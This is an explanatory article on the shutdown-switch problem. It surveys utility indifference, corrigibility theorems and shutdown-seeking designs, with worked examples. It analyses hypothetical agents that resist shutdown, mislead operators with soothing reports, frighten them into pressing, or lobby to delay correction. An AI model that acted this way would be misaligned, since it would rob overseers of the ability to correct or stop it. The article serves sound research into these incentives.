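# AI influence over the human who controls an objective switch

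## The objective switch and the operator's part in it

An objective switch is a button that, when pressed, changes an artificial agent's objective from one to another. The best-known case is a shutdown button, where the second objective is to stop safely. The person who decides whether to press the button is the operator. Her decision depends on her beliefs about the agent, her feelings and her situation. The agent's behaviour can change any of these, so it can affect whether she presses the button without interfering with the button itself.

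The worry that an AI might influence the operator is about as old as the technical work on such switches. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection, and notes that a capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonators or the human. Much of the later work treats the hardware and the human together, as routes to the same result. But engineers can try to seal a detonator off from the AI completely, whereas the AI's behaviour must be able to affect the operator, or she would not react when it misbehaved.

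### The switch problem

The standard statement comes from Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for an online reference work on AI alignment. It starts with two utility functions. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. Call the function for ordinary operation U_N and the function that takes over after a press U_S (the letters stand for "normal" and "shutdown", though U_S can be any second objective). The switch problem is to build an agent that moves from U_N to U_S when the operator presses, and that meets three goals:

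1. It keeps the button working, along with its own disposition to change objectives, even if it can rewrite its own code.
2. It does not try to prevent a press.
3. It does not try to cause a press.

The first goal is needed because simply adding a shutdown routine fails for a sufficiently capable agent. If a programmer takes an agent that maximises paperclips and adds a routine that halts it when someone presses the button, the agent still chooses its actions by how many paperclips they lead to. If it understands its own code and can edit it, it can get more paperclips by deleting the routine. The change of objective therefore has to be part of what the agent maximises, so that it scores worlds without a press by U_N and worlds with a press by U_S. The agent then has a reason to keep the routine, or to write one if it is missing. The other two goals become the hard ones, because the agent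 will usually expect a higher score in one case than in the other, and it can gain by making that case more likely.

Yudkowsky describes the switch problem as a small case of two larger ones. One is value learning, the project of having an agent acquire its objective from evidence about what people want. A switch reduces that evidence to a single observation, pressed or unpressed, that selects between two objectives. Even in this simple case, the agent may have a reason to tamper with whatever produces the observation, because its objective depends on it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains why learning values differs in this respect from learning facts. The agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and the old values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process. An agent that wants to know the boiling point of water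 seldom gains by spoiling the thermometer, but an agent learning values may well gain by tampering with the evidence, because it judges the candidate objectives by the one it has now.

The other larger problem is corrigibility, a term that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use for an agent's cooperation with people who want to correct it. They ask for at least four things. The agent should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new systems. Shutdown is the crudest correction, so a switch is a small test of corrigibility. But the switch problem as stated assumes a satisfactory U_S. Soares and colleagues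 call that assumption unrealistic, since it is far from clear, for example, what stopping safely would involve for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

These two larger problems conflict, and the switch is subject to the same conflict. According to *Learning values versus indifference*, an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values accepts them without objecting, but has no motive to learn what the right values are. An agent that is uncertain about its values has a motive to learn, but also a motive to manipulate what it learns.

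### Act, press, act

Soares and colleagues study the switch in a three-step model. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers, who act as the operator, then either press the button or don't, and the agent makes one observation, o, which shows whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. Its score depends on a1, o and a2, and is calculated using U_S if the button was pressed and U_N if it wasn't. Soares and colleagues describe U_N as the programmers' first attempt to write down their own goals. The button is there because that attempt may contain mistakes.

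The agent in this model maximises expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, so that an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5. The agent reasons backwards. For each first action and each observation it works out the best final action, written A2(a1, o). It then picks the first action with the highest value of

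E[U ; a1] = Σ p(o ; a1) · U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations and p(o ; a1) is the probability of observing o after taking a1.

The symbol a1 has two roles on the right-hand side. Inside U it represents the first action's direct results, such as work done or money spent. Inside p it represents the action's effect on the chance of a press. An agent that maximises the whole sum takes both into account, and nothing in the formula rules out raising the sum through the second effect.

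The operator has no symbol of her own. She is part of p, the environment that the agent's action affects. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes the same choice in a causal diagram, where a path runs from the agent's first decision to the human's request, then to the agent's second decision, to whether the system shuts down, and finally to how well things go for the human. The paper treats the request as a variable that responds to its inputs because the model is about the agent's decision problem. The operator still thinks, but some of the inputs to her thinking come through the agent.

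Unlike the simpler model, Carey and Everitt's diagram separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because an agent may obey while helpers it built earlier keep running. The diagram also represents the human's own utility, whereas Soares and colleagues include only U_N, the programmers' untrusted attempt to write that utility down.

In 2010, Armstrong preferred to have something like a quantum measurement decide between the two cases, partly so that the probability would stay constant. An agent can't persuade such a device, but the device also goes off regardless of whether anything is wrong. An operator is useful because she is more likely to press the button when the agent is doing something she would object to, and an agent can exploit this responsiveness. Yudkowsky argues more generally in *User manipulation* that if reaching a goal involves steps that go through people, an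 agent has by default a reason to optimise the people too.

A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what the agent will do in each situation it might observe. "Report everything, stop if she presses, otherwise carry on" is a policy. In the three-step model, a policy covers both actions. Comparing whole policies is often easier than comparing single acts, because the effects of a habit of reporting appear only across all the cases in which the agent might have to report.

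### Acting on the button and acting on the operator

Button tampering means acting on the button, its wiring or the agent's own response to it. Soares and colleagues mention disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking access to the button and building new agents that have no button. Operator influence means any effect of the agent's acts on whether the operator presses the button. Soares and colleagues include an example of this in the same passage, psychological manipulation of the programmers. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, likewise lists promises and threats alongside disabled off-switches. Yudkowsky, writing on Arbital, contrasts the two. An agent that would do better after a press might build a robotic arm and push the button itself, or it might try to motivate its programmers to push it, and he finds the second more worrying.

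Formal work tends to group tampering with the switch and deceiving the operator together because both can have the same effect on the chance of a press. In Thornley's basic setting, the agent can leave the button unmanipulated, in which case the chance of a press is g. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the chance to some f below g, or try to cause one, which raises it to some h above g. Cutting the wire and lying to the operator both count as ways of lowering the chance from g to f. This is enough for proving theorems about incentives, but it hides a practical difference. Engineers can take away the agent's access to the wire, since nobody needs it to have that access. But the operator needs the agent's reports, and a misleading report reaches her through the same channel as an honest one.

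An agent can influence the operator through her beliefs or her mood. It might leave a side effect out of a progress report, so that she doesn't know she has a reason to press the button. The running example in Carey and Everitt is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. By shaping the conversation, the chatbot can affect whether the person ever tells it to stop. One can imagine it being so warm that breaking off feels unkind, even to someone who knows the conversation is doing her no good.

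The operator's circumstances are the easiest channel of influence to overlook. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has moved a hospital's records into a system that only it can run. The operator may be calm, fully informed and undeceived, but she still does not press the switch, because stopping the agent would now do more damage than letting it continue. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives a similar list, divided differently, of things that an AI system might have an incentive to alter: human behaviour, beliefs, preferences and psychological states.

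Operator influence is not bad in itself. It includes truthful warnings that lead the operator to press the switch and truthful reassurances that lead her not to. Soares and colleagues describe a case of reassurance in which an agent goes to extra trouble to ensure that a new subagent will accept correction, and the programmers, seeing this, become less inclined to shut it down. Manipulation is only the illegitimate part of operator influence, and people disagree about where that part begins.

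Read literally, the third goal of the switch problem, "do not cause a press", might seem to rule out the truthful warning. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops this requirement from his own version because it may not be bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Thornley keeps the requirement but limits when it applies. In a reply to a reader of *The shutdown problem three theorems*, he agrees that nobody wants agents to hold the probability of shutdown constant in every situation. His first theorem concerns situations in which the agent can affect only that probability. A truthful warning typically does more than change the probability, because it makes the press depend on whether something is wrong.

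Operator influence is also easy to miss in testing. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven language models, inserting shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and checking whether the agents stopped. They acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. The test begins when the request arrives, after this kind of influence has had its effect.

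### A running example

A small hypothetical example allows designs to be compared on equal terms. Its numbers are invented, chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and don't describe any real system.

An agent is about to start a long task and will report to its operator along the way. It first chooses a reporting policy that it cannot change later. With probability 0.2, the agent finds a drastic plan during the task. Carrying out this plan is worth 50 by U_N, but the operator would stop it if she understood it, because U_N leaves out something she cares about. With probability 0.8, the agent finds no such plan, and doing the task in the ordinary way is worth 10 by U_N. If the operator presses the switch, the agent abandons the task and gets 4 by U_S, whether or not it found the plan.

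The agent can give the operator candid reports or soothing ones. With candid reports, she understands what is going on and presses the switch exactly when the agent has found the drastic plan. With soothing reports, she never learns enough to object, so she presses it only by accident, 1% of the time, regardless of what the agent has found.

| | Drastic plan found | No drastic plan |
|---|---|---|
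| Probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value by U_N if she does not press | 50 | 10 |
| Value by U_S if she presses | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of a press, candid reports | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of a press, soothing reports | 1% | 1% |

In the three-step model, the agent first chooses a reporting policy, the operator then presses the button or does not, and the agent finally completes the task or shuts down. The choice of policy affects only when the operator presses. The chance of finding the plan stays at 0.2, and the values in the table do not change. The agent never touches the button under either policy, so the example contains operator influence but no button tampering.

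Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged, so the 4 alone doesn't measure how good a shutdown is. It matters once U_N and U_S enter a single score, because the agent can then compare it with the 10 and the 50. With a different number, a designer could have had an agent that behaves the same way after a press but quite differently before one.

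The example also helps introduce the notation do(...), which stands for an intervention. Under candid reports, anyone who sees that the operator has pressed can infer that the agent found the drastic plan. Suppose instead that someone sets the button to "pressed" by hand, regardless of what the operator thinks. That press is no evidence about the plan, so the probability that the agent found it remains 0.2. The notation do(press) refers to this second case. Carey and Everitt define it as replacing the rule in the causal model that made the press depend on other things with the fixed value "pressed". The press still has its usual consequences, but its usual causes no longer affect it. Under soothing reports, the only presses are accidents, so neither seeing a press nor setting one by hand gives an onlooker any evidence about the plan.

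## Why the agent gains by swaying the operator

The simplest way to build the switch is to combine the two objectives unchanged, using U_N to score outcomes without a press and U_S to score outcomes with one. Soares and colleagues start with this design. It makes the agent change objectives after a press, but also gives it a reason to sway the operator beforehand.

In the running example, candid reports give the agent 10 with probability 0.8 and 4, after a press, with probability 0.2:

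0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

With soothing reports, the operator hardly ever presses. A run without a press is then worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 on average, and the policy as a whole is worth

0.99 × 18 + 0.01 × 4 = 17.86.

The agent chooses the soothing reports because their expected utility is 9.06 higher. All of the gain comes from the runs in which it finds the drastic plan, where soothing reports raise its utility from a certain 4 to an average of 49.54. In ordinary runs they lower its utility slightly, because an accidental press sometimes interrupts harmless work. Comparing the two expected utilities is enough to lead the agent to this choice, even if it has no preference for deception or fear of shutdown.

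If a designer tries to fix this by making shutdown worth more than 4, the agent still prefers soothing reports to candid ones until shutdown is worth about 51.7. Well before that point, it also has a reason to get the operator to press. Suppose it could also send alarming reports, which make the operator press every time, whatever the agent has found. The three policies then compare as follows.

| Value of shutdown by U_S | Candid reports | Soothing reports | Alarming reports |
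|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.8 | 17.86 | 4 |
| 18 | 11.6 | 18 | 18 |
| 30 | 14 | 18.12 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 | 18.42 | 60 |

Candid reporting is never the agent's best option. Even at 18, where the agent is indifferent between the operator always pressing and almost never pressing, it ranks candour well below both. A candid agent loses the 50 whenever it is at stake, because that is when an informed operator presses.

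### Paying to change the odds

Soares and colleagues prove two theorems about the plain combination. For simplicity, they let U_S give the agent a fixed payoff, c, for shutting down after a press and a lower one for carrying on, so after a press the agent shuts down and receives c.

Theorem 1 compares two first actions. The default action is worth v by U_N if no press follows. The other action makes a press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers, but it has a cost χ, so it is worth only v − χ if no press follows. Let q be the chance of no press after the default action, and let δ be the amount by which the other action raises that chance. The two expected utilities are

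default: q·v + (1 − q)·c

interfering: (q + δ)·(v − χ) + (1 − q − δ)·c.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

δ·(v − χ − c) − q·χ.

The first term is what the agent gains by interfering: with extra probability δ, it gets v − χ where it would have got c. The second is what it wastes, since it also pays χ in the cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. The gain exceeds the waste whenever c is below

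ζ = v − χ − q·χ/δ.

There is always a shutdown payoff low enough that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely. Conversely, by Theorem 2, if an action scores worse on U_N but makes a press more likely, the agent will take it when c is high enough.

Suppose the default action is worth 10 if the operator doesn't press the switch, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by taking an action worth 9 instead. It does so if shutdown is worth less than 7.75. If shutdown is worth 4, for example, interfering has an expected value of 8.5, compared with 7 for the default. Now suppose the action worth 9 instead raises the chance of a press to 90%. The agent would take it if shutdown were worth more than 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent leaves the operator alone because neither kind of interference gains enough to make up for the less valuable action.

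This safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering, and when it loses nothing, only the value 10 remains. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest, for their simplified model, setting c equal to the most the agent could get by U_N without a press. They note that a rough match may be enough when the agent would lose a lot by manipulating the operator, but that the match must be closer when it would lose less. An agent that already writes the operator's reports loses almost nothing by slanting them, so a rough match gives little protection against this kind of influence.

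They also warn that their formal condition, an action that scores worse by U_N and lowers the chance of a press, is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Honest reassurance about a correctable subagent can meet the condition without manipulating anyone. The soothing reports deceive the operator but don't meet the condition, because they don't score worse by U_N. When no press occurs, the candid policy leaves only ordinary runs, worth 10 each, while the soothing policy leaves runs worth 18 on average. The theorems establish that an agent will accept a lower U_N score to sway the operator, but in this example it doesn't have to.

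### Thornley's First Theorem

The proofs above assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions about preferences. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These options differ only in the probability of a press, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering.

The premises concern lotteries. A lottery here is a range of possible futures, each with the probability that the agent assigns to it. There are six premises:

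1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what other lotteries are available.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. If two futures differ only in that respect, it is indifferent between them.
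4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
5. Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, and a correspondingly lower chance of Y, to the reverse.

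An agent that satisfies all six conditions will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the switch if it prefers what follows when nobody does, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what follows one.

The proof uses the third and fourth premises to show that the agent is indifferent between the futures that follow a press, whichever action came before, and likewise between the futures without a press. For the agent, the three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make a press. Backward Induction means that the agent evaluates its actions this way, Transitivity extends its preference between a press and no press from one action to another, and Better Chances means that it chooses the action most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

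The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between a press and no press, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. It adds the premise of Completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Thornley imagines a fact-finding agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the rest, it has a reason to prevent a press or to cause one.

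A designer can escape the First Theorem only by making an agent that violates at least one of its premises. Some premises look hard to give up. An agent without Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and Thornley regards Better Chances as close to a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty. Armstrong's correction to the agent's utility, which the next section covers, drops Option Set Independence.

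Designers might try to make the third premise false by training an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that they could confirm that the dislike was general enough or strong enough, and he argues from a further theorem that patient agents will sometimes make large sacrifices to interfere. An agent trained not to block someone's way to the button might learn only that, and could still give her misleading arguments or hide what she would object to.

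The theorem's setting fits influence that changes only how often the operator presses the switch. Suppose the operator in the running example pressed at random in one run out of five. The agent would expect 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 4 = 15.2. By keeping her too busy to press more than 1% of the time, it could raise this to 17.86, a gain of 2.66. Switching from candid to soothing reports falls outside the setting because it also changes which runs she stops. Before any influence, the informed operator and the random one both press in 20% of runs, but the agent gains 9.06 by misleading the first and only 2.66 by distracting the second. The good judgement that makes the switch useful therefore also increases what the agent gains by swaying the operator.

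### Preferences after a request

Thorstad questions how much the proof shows about an agent that someone has asked to stop, though he does not dispute the proof itself. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but given that he has been told to drop it, he would rather drop it. The first preference is unconditional, and the second is conditional on the request. According to Thorstad, the First Theorem describes only the unconditional preferences of an agent that has received no request.

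He adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. People who ask an AI to stop may know of a danger that it has missed, so the request should make the agent think a catastrophe is more likely if it continues. Many agents would then prefer shutdown, even if they satisfied all six premises. The request also becomes part of the agent's history, and an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between obeying a request and resisting it, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent violates the third premise.

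An agent that treats a request as a warning may then help cause its own shutdown. Thorstad has dropped the ban on causing a press, and so need not count this as a fault.

Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports serious alarm only with further assumptions, such as that agents will care little about human preferences even when people state them emphatically. Thornley does argue that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. He thinks Thornley's point falls far short of showing that an agent would ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe.

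The reply is strong once the operator has made a request, but soothing reports take effect before then. An operator who receives them sees nothing wrong and asks for nothing, so the agent has no request to learn from or respect. Thorstad's version of the problem does require agents not to prevent requests, but a preference for obeying requests gives an agent no reason to make sure that they come. An agent that always obeys them may still learn to hide the behavior that would prompt them.

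Uncertainty might give the agent a reason to keep the operator informed. Thorstad draws on work including *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot has a reason to preserve the switch only if it is unsure how good the outcome would be and treats the human's decision as evidence about it. Such a robot would also seem to have some reason to keep her informed, because her silence is poor evidence that all is well if she knows nothing.

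This helps only with mistakes about things the agent is uncertain of. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and assume that they can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The AI is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it is certain of the instruction itself, and Soares and colleagues expect it to resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The agent in the running example has no doubts about U_N, so it would treat the operator's objection to the drastic plan as an obstacle.

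### When the agent wants a press

If the agent values shutdown too highly, it has the opposite incentive, to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't press its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it. Because an operator presses the button when something alarms her, such an agent has a reason to alarm her. False reports may be enough, but if she checks them, real damage will be more convincing.

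An AI that threatens people to get more computing power risks being switched off, but if the AI wants to shut down, switching it off gives it what it wants. People could limit the damage by agreeing to shut it down at once, though they would then lose the agent's work whenever it made a plausible threat.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, since it stops before doing any work. Goldstein and Robinson address this problem by putting obstacles between the AI and shutdown. The designers might lock the shutdown button in a safe with cryptographic codes and offer the AI access once it has completed its tasks. If the AI learns to hack before then, it opens the safe and shuts itself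 down, so the goal acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability. They also argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing and easier to reward in training.

They consider two worries about manipulation: the AI might hurt people to make them press the button, or people might press it so often that the AI gets nothing done. In their view, both are problems with the design of the obstacles, and a shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again. For example, an AI meant to produce cute pictures of animals might produce disturbing ones to get itself switched off. In the next version, the designers could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power until it has too little left to manipulate anyone or speed up the process. Misbehaving would then be a worse route to shutdown than doing the work.

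But a slow shutdown deters only the misbehaviour that designers recognise. An agent can still get a quick shutdown by convincing its operator that it has finished the job. Disturbing pictures do little harm, but an agent in charge of something important could do lasting damage before anyone stopped it, and building a better second version would not undo the damage.

Goldstein and Robinson allow that there may be no adequate obstacles for a superintelligent agent, but they say a decisive objection would have to show that designing such obstacles is impossible. This asks a lot of critics, when anyone about to release such an agent needs a positive reason to think the particular obstacles will work. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process, then deploying AIs with other goals. This would avoid manipulation aimed at shutdown after release,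 but, as they acknowledge, the deployed systems would lack the tripwire.

Training could also produce a slightly different goal. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that comes to value pressing the button and disconnects the button so that it can keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure in which an agent earns proxy rewards for steps towards shutdown and stays on to collect more. Such an agent might keep its operator alarmed while making sure she never quite presses the button.

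*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the proposal by making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, restricted environments it is not supposed to leave. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weaker. An AI that gets out of the inner sandbox finds a simple shutdown button. The designers try to ensure that any worrying ability also provides a quick way out of the inner sandbox, so that the AI uses that ability to shut itself down.

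Conitzer applies the same idea to manipulation. An AI that does useful work needs some channel to people, and it might use that channel to persuade them to act for it. He concludes that if the AI can do this but can't leave the inner sandbox, the inner sandbox is too strong. One of his remedies is to have the inner sandbox open when the AI solves a set of puzzles about what other people think and want. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating the people the AI talks to.

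That comparison is hard to guarantee because how easy it is to manipulate someone depends on the person and the day. A tired operator who has grown fond of the system may be easier to win over than any puzzle is to solve. Conitzer says that designers may not get all such judgements right. He also sketches an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, mainly to show how much the proof has to assume. It assumes that every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and that developers test an AI with abilities between the two before they build anything stronger. It also assumes that this AI leaves and presses the button immediately, and that the developers then stop building stronger systems.

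He has doubts about the last assumption in particular, since developers who lose a useful system may restart it with a stronger inner sandbox. If they do this repeatedly, the sandbox gets harder to leave each time, while the people on the other end of the channel stay as easy to persuade as before. Eventually, persuading someone to press the switch may be the easiest way for the AI to reach its goal.

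## Utility indifference and what it leaves

A fixed value for shutdown balances the two objectives only while the agent's prospects stay the same. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent between carrying on and shutting down, and then wins a lottery. It now expects a much higher value of U_N, so it has a reason to keep the operator from pressing the switch. An agent that suffers a setback has a reason to get the operator to press it. In 2010 Armstrong proposed an approach called utility indifference, which builds the balancing value into the utility function itself, as a quantity that changes with the agent's current expectations.

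### The correction term

Soares and colleagues work out a version for their three-step model. If the operator doesn't press, the agent's score is U_N, as before. If she does, its score is U_S plus a correction that depends on the first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1].

The bar means "given that", so the first term is the average value by U_N, after a1, of the runs in which she does not press. This term is a bonus that makes up for the U_N score the agent loses if she presses, which removes the agent's reason to prevent a press. The second term is the average value by U_S of the runs in which she does press. It is a penalty that cancels whatever the agent expects to get from U_S, which removes the agent's reason to cause a press.

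One can calculate f without circularity, even though the U_S score depends on what the agent does after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. Because f is the same for every final action, it doesn't affect which one is best, so one can work out the agent's behaviour after a press from U_S alone and then calculate f. For the same reason, the agent changes objectives once it observes a press, and acts just as a U_S-maximiser would.

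Theorem 4 follows by substitution. After a press, the agent expects

E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1],

which is also what it expects if nobody presses. When two outcomes are worth the same, their odds don't matter, so the value of the first action is simply

E[U ; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1].

Under the plain combination, with shutdown worth 4, the agent chose an action worth 9 over one worth 10 because the first made a press less likely. The corrected agent scores the two actions at 9 and 10, so it chooses the second and doesn't influence the operator. It won't accept any loss in U_N merely to change the chance of a press, because that chance no longer appears in the sum. The shutdown value of 4 no longer appears either, so the designer doesn't have to guess a safe value for it.

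Before the operator decides, then, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press. (One consequence is that it spends nothing on making the machines it builds obey the switch, but that is a fault in the agent's machinery and not a way of swaying the operator.)

A taxi ride illustrates compensation. Bob is driving to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for each minute he arrives before midnight. His customer, Alice, can redirect him by radio to St Paul's Cathedral. If she does so when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, his fare goes up by £10 to cover the longer drive. If the cathedral is closer, his fare goes down. Bob therefore has no reason to talk Alice into or out of a change of plan, or to prepare for one. He won't take a route that is one minute slower but keeps him close to both places, because he loses nothing by being far from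 the cathedral when she calls.

### Lobbying in a simulated car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that can use politics to delay its own correction. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns it 2 at first, an electric car always earns 1, and later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones. The people in this world gradually turn against petrol cars. If the agent doesn't interfere, they press a button at the end of step 6, after which each new petrol car costs the agent 2.

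The agent can also use a step to lobby for an earlier or later press, building nine petrol cars in that step instead of ten. Holtman defines the agent's lobbying power as the number of steps by which one such action moves the press. An extra step of petrol production earns 20 instead of the 10 from electric cars, and a step of lobbying loses only the 2 from the missing car, so even weak lobbying can be worthwhile.

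| Lobbying power | What the uncorrected agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Builds petrol cars until the press, then electric cars |
| 0.2 | Lobbies once and delays the press by a step |
| 0.5 | Lobbies from the first step until just before the press |
| 1.0 | Starts lobbying as the press approaches and delays it to the end of the factory's life |
| 2.0 | Lobbies every other step from then on, and the press never comes |
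| 5.0 | Lobbies about one step in five, and the press never comes |

As an agent gains power, it eventually needs to lobby less, so the amount of lobbying people can observe is a poor guide to how much the agent affects them.

Holtman first tried setting the balance by hand. With lobbying power at 0.6, he varied what an electric car earns after the button press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it didn't lobby at all. But somebody has to find that number before the agent starts, because if people choose it when they press the button, the agent can lobby them about it instead.

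He then added a correction, computed at the moment of the press. The agent receives the value it could still have earned under the old reward and gives up the value it expects under the new one. With this correction, the agent no longer lobbied. At powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, it built petrol cars for six steps, let the press happen on time and then changed to electric cars.

This result requires the full correction. In another run, Holtman applied only 90% of it, so that the agent would give some weight to what happened after a press, and the agent began to lobby again. Full correction also causes a problem, the same one Bob causes for Alice. Although the simulated agent has exact information about when the press will come, it stops production in step 6 to improve the petrol line and never uses the improvement.

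Holtman cautions that the correction does not cancel any separate incentive within the normal reward. He gave the corrected agent the option, in step 3, of pressing the button or disabling it, and varied how many cars it would build while doing so. The agent left the button alone if interfering reduced that step's production by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and interfered if production rose by 1%. His remedy is to make interference require a lot of resources. For instance, the agent could need a steady supply of signed permission messages to continue with the old objective, so it would have to crack or steal a cryptographic key to disable the switch.

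That works better for buttons than for people, since slanting a report takes the agent almost no effort. If a glowing report also brings in orders for cars, writing it increases the agent's utility under U_N. Holtman acknowledges that an agent can satisfy all his formal conditions and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

The simulation also covers only one kind of influence. Its people press as if on a timer, which the agent can set forward or back by lobbying them. They don't press because of anything they have found out about the agent, so it can't affect what sort of situation makes them press. The agent also plans with perfect knowledge of its world, so the runs show which behaviour the reward favours but are not evidence about what a trained system would learn.

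### Managing the news

An operator who responds to evidence gives the agent an opening that a timer does not. Soares and colleagues found the problem in their own formula, with a fair coin. The agent gets 10 by U_N if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. Suppose it first builds a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Now the only runs without a press are those with heads, so

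E[U_N | not pressed; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

E[U_N | not pressed; build arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but when it does, the press gives the agent a bonus equal to the average value of the runs without a press, all of which are now worth 10. The agent behaves as though committing to press the button after tails prevented tails. The same reasoning works however rare the outcome is. If the agent gambles on a one-in-a-million prize and rigs the button to go off whenever it loses, the gamble scores as if the agent were sure to win.

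Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what learning of it would indicate about the world. They quote the philosopher David Lewis, who complained in 1981 that the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

An agent that can't reach its own button can still influence the operator who presses it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints an account by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent with the damaged belief that a press is impossible. The agent gains by terrifying the user into pressing the button whenever it has a setback, because it then concludes that setbacks are impossible too. Soares and colleagues add the reverse case, which matters more for a well-meaning operator. If people tend to shut the agent down when something happens that U_N rates very highly,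 the agent has an incentive to change them so that they leave it running.

This is the situation in the running example, where the drastic plan scores very well by U_N and an informed operator stops it. The runs without a press average 10 under candid reports and 18 under soothing ones, and by Theorem 4 those averages are now the whole score of each policy. The indifferent agent therefore gains 8 by hiding the plan from an operator who would have stopped it, compared with 9.06 without the correction. The correction does make the agent indifferent to the operator's presses, which occur in 20% of runs. But when she stops the drastic plan, the agent still receives only 10, the average of the runs she allowed to continue, instead of the 50 it would have received from the plan. This loss of 40 in a fifth of runs accounts for the whole difference of 8.

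Utility indifference protects the other operator from the earlier comparison, who presses at random in one run out of five, but gives little protection to the one with good judgement. When the random operator doesn't press, that gives no information about the run. Runs without a press therefore average 18 whether or not the agent distracts her, and the agent's gain from keeping her busy falls from 2.66 to zero.

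The agent gains from changing which situations she presses in, even if the overall chance of a press stays the same. Suppose some reporting policy kept that chance at 20% but shifted every press from runs with the drastic plan to ordinary runs. The runs without a press would then have an average U_N of 20 instead of 10.

Taken to its limit, this gives the agent a reason to invert its reports. It could describe every ordinary run as an emergency, so that the operator always presses, and soothe her whenever it has found the drastic plan. Then every run without a press contains the plan, and the policy scores 50. An uncorrected agent has no reason to do this, because frightening her in an ordinary run lowers its score from 10 to 4. Inverted reports would score about 13.1 for that agent, below the 17.86 for plain soothing ones. So the correction leaves most of the old incentive to mislead her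 and adds a new one to frighten her when nothing is wrong.

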